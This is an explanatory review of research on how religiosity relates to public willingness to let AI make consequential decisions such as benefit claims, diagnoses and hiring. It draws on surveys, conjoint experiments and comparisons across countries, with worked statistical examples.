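# Religious belief and public willingness to delegate consequential decisions to AI

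## Delegation to AI and religiosity, and how each is measured

Governments, hospitals, courts and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them make decisions about people, and some let an AI system make the decision itself. People differ in how far they accept this, and researchers have tried to explain the difference partly by religious belief. Their evidence comes from opinion surveys, comparisons between countries, psychological questionnaires and experiments. In some studies more religious people fear AI more, while in others they trust it more. These results conflict partly because researchers have defined and measured both acceptance of AI and religiosity in different ways.

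Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, rather than using it as a tool or asking its advice. A decision is consequential if it seriously affects someone's health, liberty, income, education or moral standing.

### From advice to full delegation

Whether to grant a disability benefit claim is a good example of a consequential decision. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid over $195 billion in compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. There are four levels of delegation to AI. At the lowest, a caseworker reads the veteran's medical file and decides alone. At the second, software searches the file and offers a summary or a recommendation, but the caseworker still decides. At the third, the AI decides, but a human can reverse the result, either in a check before it takes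 effect or on appeal. At the highest, the AI decides alone and its decision is final.

VA officials describe AI's role in disability claims as advisory. Software called Automated Decision Support sorts the evidence in a veteran's file and compiles a summary sheet for the employee who decides the rating, according to The War Horse, a news site on military affairs. One official told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim, U.S. Medicine reported. Automation has gone further with claims by veterans' survivors. The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a period in which automated decisions granted benefits in an estimated 8,100 cases. At least 2 percent of those grants contained errors that led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in all. In some of these cases, no medical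 evidence tied the death to a disability from military service. A question about "AI at the VA" would not distinguish between AI that advises an employee and automation that grants a claim.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* draws a line on this ladder by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". On that wording, a right of appeal is not enough to make a decision human, because the appeal comes after the decision. Approval by a caseworker who never reads the recommendations may not be enough either. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), has reported evidence that organisations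 apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 1,462 people in the UK, about half of whom were claiming Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Respondents said whether a public servant or an AI program should decide such claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). When the two were equally fast and accurate, the average answer was 45.4, a slight preference for the human. Claimants favoured the human more than non-claimants did, by an average of 5.7 points. Some respondents also read that anyone unfairly rejected could seek redress from a human. They understood this, but it made no statistically significant difference to their preferences. This is one result about one safeguard, and a human check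 before the rejection was sent might have mattered more. Still, it suggests that lawyers care more than claimants about whether an AI decision is reversible or final.

Reversal can also mean that the government takes the whole task back from the AI system. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ask whether this is possible, and they analyze AI in public administration the way political scientists analyze an official who acts on a minister's behalf. An appeals officer may be able to overturn the veteran's rejection even if the agency has let its experienced caseworkers go and can no longer manage without the software. Survey questions about a single decision don't measure whether the government could take the task back.

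Most public opinion research has not examined the higher levels of delegation to AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications, of which 99 concerned AI in general and only 18 concerned automated decision-making. They also found that writers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, though a patient can trust a diagnostic program as a tool and still refuse to let it choose the treatment. Findings about AI in general are then treated as evidence on delegation. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, introduce their study of what people will delegate with a Pew Research Center survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, a figure compatible with almost any view on who should decide a benefit claim.

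Wheeler and colleagues asked about delegation directly. They gave 289 US adults everyday tasks in nine areas of life and asked how much of each task, from none to all, they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. Respondents would delegate more in travel and communication than in physical or mental health. Of the usable written answers, 66 percent asked for help or collaboration and 48 percent asked the AI to carry out the task, so some asked for both. The survey can't show how religion relates to these preferences because its background questions covered age, income, education and political orientation but not religion. It also admitted only people who had already used AI, which excludes anyone who avoids it on principle. Larger surveys, including one of 35 countries, have asked who should decide, but such questions remain a small part of the literature.

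### What counts as religious

Religiosity is how religious a person is, and questionnaires can measure at least five parts of it. Belief covers God, an afterlife or the truth of scripture. Practice covers prayer and attendance at services. Affiliation is membership of a church or other tradition, and self-description is whether people call themselves religious. The fifth part, also commonly measured, is how important religion is in their lives.

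A person can be religious by one measure and not by another. For example, a retired teacher in Copenhagen might belong to the Church of Denmark, pay the church tax and have had her children baptised, but not believe in God and never pray. A survey of affiliation and a survey of belief could put her at opposite ends of their scales. A housebound veteran who prays every morning would score high on prayer and low on attendance. In Japan, many people visit shrines at New Year but tell interviewers that they have no religion.

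If a sample includes enough such people, the choice of measure can reverse the finding. In an invented sample, 100 people have each said whether an AI should be allowed to decide benefit claims.

| Belongs to a religion | Prays daily | People | Would let the AI decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 40 | 24 |
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 8 |
| No | No | 30 | 12 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 2 |

Of the 60 people who belong to a religion, 32 (53 percent) accept the AI, compared with 35 percent of those who do not belong. A researcher who measured affiliation would correctly report that religious people are more willing to delegate. Of the 30 who pray daily, only 10 (33 percent) accept it, compared with 51 percent of the rest, so a researcher who measured prayer would correctly report the opposite. Averaging the items into one index would not resolve this conflict, because the cultural member and the solitary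 believer would get similar scores.

Religiosity is also hard to compare across countries. Attendance is a better measure for some traditions than for others, and people say religion is "very important in my life" with their neighbours in mind, so the answer may mean something different in Lagos than in Stockholm.

### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even though the algorithm does as well or better. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Their participants made forecasts, for instance of how well MBA students would do, and chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's predictions or to a human's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. *The guarded engagement loop*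 summarises the finding as people losing more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after the same error, and stresses how much later results vary. The original effect was a reaction to visible error, and the term became shorthand for a general dislike of machines only later.

Two large syntheses from 2025 report their results in Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the usual spread of individual answers. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined experiments with 76,142 participants over two decades and found an average aversion to AI of d = −0.21. This means about 58 in 100 people judging the human option would score it above the average score for the AI option. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which covers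 163 studies, people preferred AI (d = 0.27) where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and otherwise avoided it (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan gives sales forecasts and the dating of paintings as examples of tasks where people prefer AI. People would probably avoid it for a benefit claim that depends on the condition of one person's spine.

The preference for human ethical advice appears weaker among people who have read an AI's advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) found that 72.6 percent of those asked before seeing any advice preferred a human adviser, while 53.2 percent of those who had read both a columnist's answer and an AI's favoured the human one. However, the two groups answered slightly different questions, and all participants kept the decision themselves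 rather than delegating it.

To explain this variation, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) propose in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* that people weigh the control they give up against the benefit they expect, and that the weights depend on the kind of decision. They tested this with conjoint experiments, in which participants compare two options that differ on several features at once. In the first, 211 people in the UK imagined investing part of their income and indicated on a seven-point scale whether they preferred a human expert or an algorithm. Each option promised a return of either 3 or 21 percent. Participants either had the final say or were told that the decision "is made for you" and the money leaves the account automatically. The experiment therefore compared advice with full delegation for both the human and the algorithm.

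Participants showed no significant preference for the human as such. The size of the algorithm's return mattered most, accounting for about 26 percent of the variation in answers, while whether the algorithm left them control accounted for about 1 percent. In a second experiment, 210 people received a real pound to invest, and control had no significant effect.

The third experiment was about dating, and the options promised a match with 75 or 95 percent accuracy. Control now mattered more than benefit, with the algorithm's control accounting for 15 percent of the variation and its accuracy for 10 percent. People preferred an algorithm that left the final choice to the user over a human matchmaker who did not (5.55 on the scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is definitely the algorithm). When the two offered equal control, people leaned slightly towards the human, at about 3.1.

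The design is stronger than most because participants saw the same facts about both options, but its reach is limited. Participants had only a pound to lose, the dates were imaginary, and nobody decided on a medical treatment or a prison sentence. The trade-off is still useful for thinking about religion, which could affect it in more than one way. Believers might expect less benefit from an AI's decision or value control more. They might also reject the trade-off because they hold that some judgements belong to beings who can answer for them morally. This last position would look like algorithm aversion in the data, but it involves no mistake about the algorithm's accuracy.

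### Correlations, odds ratios, controls and mediation

Much of the evidence on religion and AI consists of statistical associations, and four ideas are enough to read it.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. In the UK study by Dong and colleagues, reluctance to let the AI decide correlated with loss of trust in the government that would use it at 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among others, which is very strong for opinion data. For an example of a weak correlation, suppose half of a sample is religious, and 45 percent of the religious half and 55 percent of the other half accept an AI decision. The correlation between being religious and accepting the decision is then −0.10. In a survey of 1,000 people, that would pass the usual test of statistical significance, even though nearly half of the religious group would accept the decision.

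An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. If 40 of 100 religious people accept an AI judge, their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If 50 of 100 non-religious people do, their odds are 50 to 50, or 1. The odds ratio is 0.67, but the religious group is a fifth less likely to accept the judge, not a third. Acceptance rates of 2 and 3 percent give nearly the same ratio, 0.66, though the gap is one percentage point instead of ten, so an odds ratio means little without the underlying percentages.

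Researchers add a control variable to rule out a rival explanation. Suppose 80 of 100 religious respondents are old, compared with 20 of 100 non-religious respondents, and the rest are young. If 30 percent of old people and 60 percent of young people accept AI decisions, whatever their religion, then 36 of the religious and 54 of the non-religious respondents accept them. This 18-point gap is entirely due to age, and comparing respondents only within the same age group removes it. Wheeler and colleagues controlled for many variables at once and found that worry about privacy was not associated with how much people would delegate once the model included trust, expected savings and the other factors.

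Mediation is a statistical account in which one variable is linked to another through a third. Suppose each step up a religiosity scale is associated with half a step more belief that humans are unique. Among equally religious people, each step of that belief is associated with 0.4 of a step less willingness to delegate. The indirect path is then 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2. If the total association between religiosity and willingness is −0.3, belief in human uniqueness doesn't account for the remaining −0.1. Paths can also cancel each other out. If religiosity also raised trust in authorities, and that trust raised willingness by 0.3 for each step of religiosity, the total would be zero and a survey would find no overall association, even though both paths existed.

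Testing for a mediator and adjusting for a control variable involve nearly the same calculation, and only a causal assumption distinguishes them. Religiosity cannot make anyone older, so adjusting for age removes a distortion. But religiosity may well make someone believe in human uniqueness, and adjusting for that belief would remove part of the influence being studied. A single survey also cannot establish which came first. People who already dislike the idea of machine judges may persuade themselves that humans are unique, and the survey results could look the same.

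### Two meanings of "AI governance regime"

The phrase "AI governance regime" can mean rules that govern AI, or government carried out by means of AI. Biały and colleagues use "governance" in the first sense, to mean how organisations should manage AI under ethical norms and law. Wuttke and colleagues study government by means of AI, in tax, welfare and bail decisions. In their UK experiment, describing AI as making public services more efficient raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the description emphasised that officials could not understand the system, reverse the arrangement or offer a way to challenge it, both trust and sense of control fell sharply.

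People's views on regulating AI need not match their views on delegating decisions to it. One voter might want strict rules because she thinks no machine should decide a disability claim, while another might want them so that machines can decide all such claims correctly. Support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of unwillingness to delegate. Legitimacy, the acceptance or acceptability of something as rightfully binding, is also a separate question for a law about AI and for an AI's ruling. A single statute can involve both regulation and delegation. The UK's 2025 act sets rules for AI, some of which make it easier for an agency to let software decide.

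## Surveys of religiosity and attitudes to AI within countries

Researchers comparing more and less religious people in the same survey have found small differences in opposite directions. Among students in Poland and the UK, those who practised a religion trusted AI more. Among American adults, more religious people worried about it slightly more. In an international survey, the least religious people viewed robots most favourably. At a university in Japan, the pattern varied by religion. All four surveys predate 2025, and far more people use AI now.

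### Students in Poland and the UK

Kozak and Fel (2024), in *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, surveyed 1,088 students in Poland and 1,010 in the UK in late 2023 and early 2024. Students rated six uses of AI from 1 to 5: medical services in which AI replaces doctors, self-driving cars, financial transactions, the student's own professional duties, childcare and legal services. The ratings were added to give a trust score from 6 to 30. Students who did not practise a religion averaged 11.7 points, irregular practisers 13.8 and regular practisers 14.2. The gap between regular practice and none is modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations. All three averages are below 18, the score of a student who chose the middle rating every time, so even regular practisers were on average unwilling to hand these tasks to AI, though less so than the other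 students.

Kozak and Fel then ran a regression to estimate how much the score changes with one factor while the others stay the same. Practice still predicted more trust after they controlled for nationality, gender, year of study and country of study. But their table contains a mistake. The row for practice repeats two figures from the row for country of study, and its coefficient (0.497) reappears with a minus sign in the next row. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives a test statistic of about 5, but the printed one is 6.1. The link is probably real, since the plain averages differ in the same direction, but its size after the controls is uncertain.

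In their discussion, Kozak and Fel write that self-reported religiosity is also associated with trust, but none of their tables includes it. The tables cover practice, affiliation and whether the student's religious life was growing, declining or stable. The students did rate their own belief, and *Religijność studentów a emocje wobec sztucznej inteligencji* ("Students' religiosity and emotions towards artificial intelligence"; Fel, Kozak and Di Maggio, 2024) describes the scale, which ran from unbelieving to deeply believing. But the published evidence on trust concerns practice. Kozak and Fel also write that students whose religious life was changing in either direction trusted AI more than those whose religious life was stable. The averages were 14.4 for growth, 12.5 for decline and 12.4 for stability, so only the growing group stands out.

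Affiliation had a weaker link with trust. Students with no religion averaged 12.4, Christians 12.6 and followers of other religions 14.1. Fel and Kozak (2025), in *Religion and Emotions Towards Artificial Intelligence*, compared the same three groups on seven emotions towards AI. The groups did not differ in fear. Followers of other religions felt more trust than Christians or the non-religious, but also more sadness, anger and disgust. Students with no religion felt a little less joy than Christians and a little more disgust. These results come from the paper's table of comparisons, but Fel and Kozak reverse several of them in their commentary, where they say Christians had the highest trust. The table is more credible, because it ranks the three groups on trust in the same order as the 2024 paper.

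Religion may not be the cause of these differences. The 277 "non-Christians" were 167 Muslims, 38 Jehovah's Witnesses (who consider themselves Christians) and 72 others. Of the 277, 217 studied in the UK, while about two thirds of the Christians studied in Poland. Students in the UK trusted AI more than students in Poland (14.0 points against 11.6), so the comparison between religions is partly a comparison between countries. Fel and Kozak did not control for country.

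### Robots, AI managers and the American public

Webster and Ivanov (2024), in *Religiosity and Attitudes towards Robots*, found that the least religious respondents viewed robots slightly more favourably than the others did. Between March 2018 and October 2019 they collected 1,263 responses to an online questionnaire in twelve languages. Respondents rated how religious they were, how important religion was to them, whether it played a positive role in their lives, and their attitude to robots from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). The least religious group averaged 5.41 on the robot scale, the middle group 5.15 and the most religious 5.17. All three groups were positive on average, and the middle and most religious groups barely differed.

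Religiosity explained 0.6 percent of the variation in attitudes, and the link disappeared once Webster and Ivanov controlled for how far respondents expected robots to benefit society and to dehumanise it. They conclude that religiosity as such is not a vital factor, but this doesn't follow. If religious people like robots less because they expect robots to damage human relationships, that expectation is a mediator rather than a rival explanation.

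*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 1,330 US adults from a commercial panel, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Respondents answered the question "How religious would you say you are?" on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI, including faked election footage, over-policing, conscious robots and an AI robot that recommends cancer treatment. Each additional point of religiosity was associated with 0.08 of a point more concern on a seven-point scale, so a very religious person would score about half a point higher than someone not at all religious. Religiosity had no significant association with support for developing AI further or with the view that its benefits outweigh its risks.

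The most tentative results concern AI in personnel management. Mantello, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *My Boss the Computer*, surveyed 1,015 students from 48 countries at Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University in Japan between July and December 2020. Students said whether managers should use AI to screen job applicants and to measure performance, and whether they themselves worried about their autonomy at work. The average of the three answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.16 lower among Muslims, 0.10 lower among Christians and 0.05 lower among Buddhists, after controlling for income, sex, subject, year, familiarity with AI and region.

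Mantello and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis, which gives a range of plausible values for each estimate. For Muslims the range is about −0.36 to +0.04, so even the largest of these differences could be zero. Strong religiosity was associated with a further drop of 0.24 among Muslims and 0.15 among Buddhists, but only 81 students called themselves very religious, and these estimates are even less certain. The further drop for very religious Christians was 0.05, and a rise is also plausible. Region was associated with larger differences, such as a gap of about 0.4 between East Asians and Europeans.

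Mantello and colleagues connect the Muslim students' worry with discrimination against Muslims and hostile portrayals in the media. On that account, Muslims are wary of AI managers because of how other people treat them rather than because of their beliefs. The Polish and British data fit this explanation poorly, because the mostly Muslim non-Christian group trusted AI most, though those students answered questions about doctors and cars rather than employers.

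### Polls in 2025 and 2026

The robot survey closed in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and the Polish and British students answered when it was about a year old. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), the share of US adults who have used a chatbot rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November. AI systems also now carry out whole tasks, so many people have tried entrusting their professional duties to AI, which was hypothetical for most students in 2023. Despite this greater familiarity, Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52 percent of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.

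Palm and colleagues found that people who had used a tool like ChatGPT worried less about AI and supported it more. If religious and non-religious people have taken up AI at different rates since 2024, the link between religiosity and concern about AI may have strengthened, weakened or reversed.

Recent polls do little to settle whether religious belief is related to willingness to delegate consequential decisions to AI. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2025 survey of 1,200 US Protestants who attend services at least monthly. Sixty-one percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity*. The figure was 67 percent among those with evangelical beliefs and 55 percent among the rest. The survey left out people who rarely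 or never attend, so it only compares different kinds of churchgoer. The question was also about AI's effect on the faith, and a churchgoer could fear AI-written sermons but be happy for AI to process a tax return.

Large national surveys have suitable samples for comparing people by religiosity. Pew Research Center, for example, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. But the headline results are for the whole public, and it is hard to find a representative survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks whether AI should make consequential decisions and compares the answers by religious attendance or belief.

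The table puts the results side by side, in order of fieldwork.

| Survey | Date and sample | Religiosity | Question about AI | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webster and Ivanov | 2018–19; 1,263 online volunteers in about 100 countries | Self-rating; importance and positive role of religion | Attitude to robots | Gender, age, education, wealth, innovativeness, expected benefits and harms; not country | Least religious slightly more favourable (5.41 v 5.17 out of 7); no link after controls |
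| Mantello and colleagues | 2020; 1,015 students at one university in Japan | Affiliation; very religious or not | AI in hiring and performance measurement; worry about autonomy | Income, sex, subject, year, familiarity with AI, region | More negative among Muslims (−0.16), Christians (−0.10) and Buddhists (−0.05); all uncertain |
| Kozak and Fel | 2023–24; 2,098 students in Poland and the UK | Practice | Willingness to entrust six tasks to AI | Nationality, gender, year, country of study, religious development | Regular practisers more trusting (14.2 v 11.7 out of 30) |
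| Fel and Kozak | Same students | Affiliation | Seven emotions | None | No difference in fear; non-Christians highest on trust, but also on anger and disgust |
| Palm and colleagues | May 2024; 1,330 US adults | Self-rating | Eight worries; support for AI; risks against benefits | AI use, trust in science, views on innovation, gender, race, education, income, party; not age | More concern (+0.08 per step); no link with support or with risks against benefits |
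| Lifeway Research | September 2025; 1,200 US Protestant churchgoers | Evangelical beliefs or not | Concern about AI's influence on Christianity | None | Evangelicals more concerned (67% v 55%) |

### Why the results conflict

The findings disagree partly because the surveys ask different questions. Two of the surveys put different questions to the same people, which is the best way to test this. In Palm and colleagues' survey, more religious respondents were more concerned about AI but no less supportive of it. Among the Polish and British students, the religious groups were equally fearful but differed in trust, so fear and trust are evidently not opposite ends of one scale. Recent polls by Barna, a Christian research firm, found that practising Christians use AI more than most Americans do, yet 65 percent of them worry about it becoming a replacement for God. In the public sample of *Subjective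 Experience in AI Systems* (2025), more religious people were more in favour of regulating or banning AI that has subjective experience, a view someone could hold while using a chatbot daily.

Results also depend on how religiosity is measured. In the student survey, students who regularly practised their religion scored 2.5 points above those who did not practise, but Christians scored only 0.2 above students with no religion. Fel and colleagues add the practice score to a belief score, so their index can't show which of the two is associated with an emotion.

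The surveys can't establish that religious practice goes with trust in AI and self-described religiosity with worry, because the surveys that used different measures of religiosity also used different questions about AI. Only Kozak and Fel's trust scores are broken down by practice, and the surveys that used self-ratings measured worry or general attitudes. A single survey with both measures of religiosity and both kinds of question would separate the effect of the measure from that of the question.

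Unusual samples can't explain the conflict on their own, because religious students were friendlier to AI in Poland and the UK but leaned the other way in Japan. The samples do limit how far the findings generalise. Nearly 70 percent of the Polish and British respondents were 22 or younger, and 64 percent were women. In Poland, students recruited other students. The robot survey reached people through email and social media, and 47 percent of its respondents had a postgraduate degree. Outside the universities, Poles are warier. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Polish pollster CBOS, Umańska and Augustyniak-Brzezińska (2024) found that 59 percent of respondents felt fear and anxiety about AI and 49 percent felt distrust. Regularly practising students at British universities may also be a poor guide to elderly parishioners in rural Poland, whose religion is the norm where they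 live.

Nationality is a more serious problem. The Polish and British survey included 509 students who were neither Polish nor British, and they had the highest trust of any group, at 15.9. Many of them probably came from more religious countries, in which case some of the apparent effect of religious practice is due to nationality. It is unclear whether Kozak and Fel's regression controls for this, because their table describes nationality as either Polish or British. The robot survey has the same weakness. Its regressions do not control for country, even though half of the Bulgarians and none of the 22 Malaysians were in the least religious group.

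Age could account for some of the American result. Palm and colleagues recorded respondents' ages, but their regression table has no row for age. Older Americans tend to be more religious, and in earlier surveys they were also less supportive of AI, so age alone could produce a small link between religiosity and concern. This bias may now run the other way, since Good Faith Media reports that younger respondents to Pew's 2026 survey were more wary of AI's negative effects than older ones. If so, a new survey that ignored age would tend to make religious people look less concerned about AI than they are.

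Gender, education and politics are less likely to explain the link between religiosity and concern about AI. In the US survey, women were 0.27 of a point more concerned than men, and women are also more religious on average, but the link remained after Palm and colleagues controlled for gender and education. Neither Republicans nor Democrats differed significantly from other respondents in concern, so party can't explain the link, although a finer measure of conservatism might. The model also adjusts for trust in science and for the belief that scientists should understand all the risks before releasing AI. Religion may shape both, in which case the 0.08 understates its total association with concern.

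The difference in questions is the best-supported explanation, because it appears within single samples. Differences between countries probably contribute to the student and robot results. The other effects are small enough that moderate flaws in sampling or analysis could reverse them.

### Whether the surveys asked about delegation

Kozak and Fel's survey came closest to asking about delegation, and it is also the one in which religious people were more willing. A medical service in which AI replaces doctors is close to full delegation, but the item doesn't specify whether a patient could have a human reverse the decision. "Legal services" could mean drafting a tenancy agreement or arguing a criminal case. Kozak and Fel analysed only the total score, so practising students' higher score might come mostly from self-driving cars and hardly at all from medicine. They also did not test for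 algorithm aversion by offering an equally accurate human as an alternative.

The students in Japan gave their views on managers who use AI to screen applicants, which could mean drawing up a shortlist or making the final rejection. In the US survey, the robot "recommends" a cancer treatment, which is advice. That item was also part of a single concern scale that included faked election footage and fraudulent phone calls, which have nothing to do with delegation. Almost 40 percent of respondents were extremely concerned about the election fakes, while 32 percent were very or extremely concerned about health care from robots. The link with religiosity is for the whole scale, so it doesn't show whether religious Americans are warier of an AI doctor. Webster and Ivanov asked about robots in hotels and tourism, not about decisions. *God or the Machine* covers a nationally representative sample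 of 1,021 Chileans, but the question was about anxiety.

Pew has asked Americans about delegation more directly. According to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025), respondents largely welcomed AI for forecasting the weather and tackling fraud but did not want it to decide how to govern the country. Seventy-three percent said it should play no role in advising people about their faith. Because this is a national figure, it could reflect believers who guard their religion, non-believers who see no use for the advice, or both.

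The benefit-claim scale that Dong and colleagues used in the UK already contains a better question. Adding this question to a national survey that also records belief, attendance and age would show whether religious people differ from others in their willingness to delegate. A second version with a right of human review would show whether reversibility matters more to religious people than to others.

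## Comparisons between more and less religious countries

Religious and non-religious people in the same country usually differ only a little in their attitudes to AI. Countries differ far more, and several of those where people are most willing to give AI a human role, such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia, are also among the most religious. Religion may be the reason, but religious countries also tend to be younger, poorer and less democratic than secular ones. Even if religion explained the differences between countries, religious people might not be more willing than their less religious neighbours.

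### Giving AI a role in 35 countries

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. The Ithra cultural centre in Saudi Arabia ran the survey online in July and August 2023. Respondents said how far they agreed with four statements about AI. On average across the countries, 75.7 percent would use an AI companion to help with everyday tasks, and 60.6 percent would talk through a minor mental health problem with a service such as a chatbot. Fewer would let an AI teacher teach their child (49.8 percent) or let an AI doctor diagnose them (45.3 percent).

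Yankouskaya and colleagues treat all four uses of AI as delegation, but a companion that helps with daily tasks is a tool, and a chatbot that discusses a worry gives advice. The teacher and the doctor come closer to delegation because the AI takes over a professional's judgement. The statement about the doctor did not specify whether a human could overrule the diagnosis, so respondents may have imagined different levels of delegation.

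The share who would accept an AI doctor's diagnosis ranged from 25.6 percent in the least willing country to 71.3 percent in the most willing. To find out how much of this variation came from differences between individuals, Yankouskaya and colleagues predicted each person's answers from gender, trust in online information, optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety and loneliness. Trust in online information mattered most. The predicted share accepting an AI doctor was 30.4 percent among people with low trust (one standard deviation below average) and 54.5 percent among people with high trust (one above). The paper says both that 5 means complete trust and that higher scores mean less trust, so this result holds only if the researchers coded the answers correctly. Other things being equal, 49.3 percent of men and 34.8 percent of women would accept the AI doctor.

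These characteristics accounted for only about 28 percent of the variation between countries. After adjusting for them, the most and least willing countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were at the higher end, and France, Sweden and the UK at the lower end. Mexico, Brazil and South Korea were in between.

Yankouskaya and colleagues list religion among the influences their analysis left out, so it can't show whether religious Egyptians are more willing than other Egyptians, or whether Egypt would be less willing if it were more secular. It does show that something about countries matters beyond the trust, mood and gender of their people. Religion could be part of that, and it may also work through characteristics the model included, such as optimism.

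The samples also weaken the comparison. Online surveys tend to over-represent people who are urban, educated and comfortable with technology, as Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge, and such people are probably less typical of Egypt than of Sweden. People in some countries are also more inclined to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which would raise the willingness score for all four roles.

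### The rankings beside national religiosity

Gallup polls people around the world on whether religion is an important part of their daily life. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, used the results for 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, and their *Supplemental Information* lists each country's average. The table gives these averages for the ten countries whose positions Yankouskaya and colleagues describe. Its last column comes from a 2025 Pew Research Center survey.

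| Country | Religion important in daily life | Willingness to give AI a role (35-country study) | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 98% | High | Not surveyed |
| Saudi Arabia | 97% | High | Not surveyed |
| India | 82% | High | 19% |
| China | 15% | High | Not surveyed |
| Brazil | 88% | Middle | 48% |
| Mexico | 64% | Middle | 35% |
| South Korea | 41% | Middle | 16% |
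| France | 29% | Low | 35% |
| UK | 29% | Low | 39% |
| Sweden | 18% | Low | 31% |

Outside China, more religious countries were more willing to delegate consequential decisions to AI, though Brazil was slightly less willing than its religiosity would suggest. China is a large exception, but the question may understate religion there, since many people make offerings to ancestors or visit temples without thinking of this as religion.

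The Pew survey does not show this pattern. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) asked nationally representative samples in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy (50 percent each), Australia (49), Brazil (48) and Greece (47). It was lowest in South Korea (16), India (19) and Israel (21).

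Both groups include religious and secular countries. Among the most concerned, the share of people who call religion important ranges from 31 percent in Australia to 88 percent in Brazil. Across the 22 countries in both the Gallup and Pew figures, the correlation between religiosity and concern is close to zero, at 0.09. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa are missing from the Gallup list, but if 90 percent of people in each called religion important, the correlation would still be −0.05.

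The two surveys' results differ partly because they covered different people. Pew interviewed Indians face to face, and fewer than half of them had heard or read even a little about AI. About a quarter gave none of the three answers about concern and excitement. India's low level of concern is therefore partly due to unfamiliarity with AI. The 35-country survey reached only Indians who use the internet. The questions also differed, and South Koreans, the least concerned public in the Pew survey, were only moderately willing to give AI a role.

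### Income, age, trust and type of government

Income could also explain differences in attitudes to AI between more and less religious countries, because people in richer countries tend to be less religious. *WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of perceptions of AI in 31 countries. The title is psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. People in countries with higher incomes and more education consistently said they understood AI less, were less willing to trust it and were less likely to expect it to change things. Western and more democratic countries also had fewer people with positive views.

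People in poorer countries may welcome AI because their alternatives are worse. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people accept AI more readily where doctors and teachers are scarce. If so, an Egyptian who would accept an AI diagnosis may be comparing it with a long wait to see a doctor, while a Swede compares it with a readily available appointment. Neither survey told respondents which alternative to assume, so willingness scores can reflect the quality of local health care as well as opinions about AI.

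Religious countries tend to have more young adults, who worry less about AI in most of the countries Pew surveyed. In Greece, 18 percent of adults under 35 were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 45 percent of those aged 35 to 49 and 59 percent of those aged 50 or over. Greece has an old population, and 47 percent of its adults overall were mainly concerned. If half its adults were under 35 and only a fifth were 50 or over, with the same views in each age group, the figure would be about 34 percent. A country as religious as Greece could therefore be much less worried about AI because its population is younger.

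Trust in institutions has a clearer relationship with concern about AI. Poushter and colleagues also asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 89 percent did in India, compared with 22 percent in Greece. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between this trust and concern is −0.51, so people tend to worry less in countries where trust is higher. But trust may not be the cause, because people who are excited about AI may assume that their government will handle it well. In Greece, 51 percent of those who were mainly excited trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 16 percent of those who were mainly concerned.

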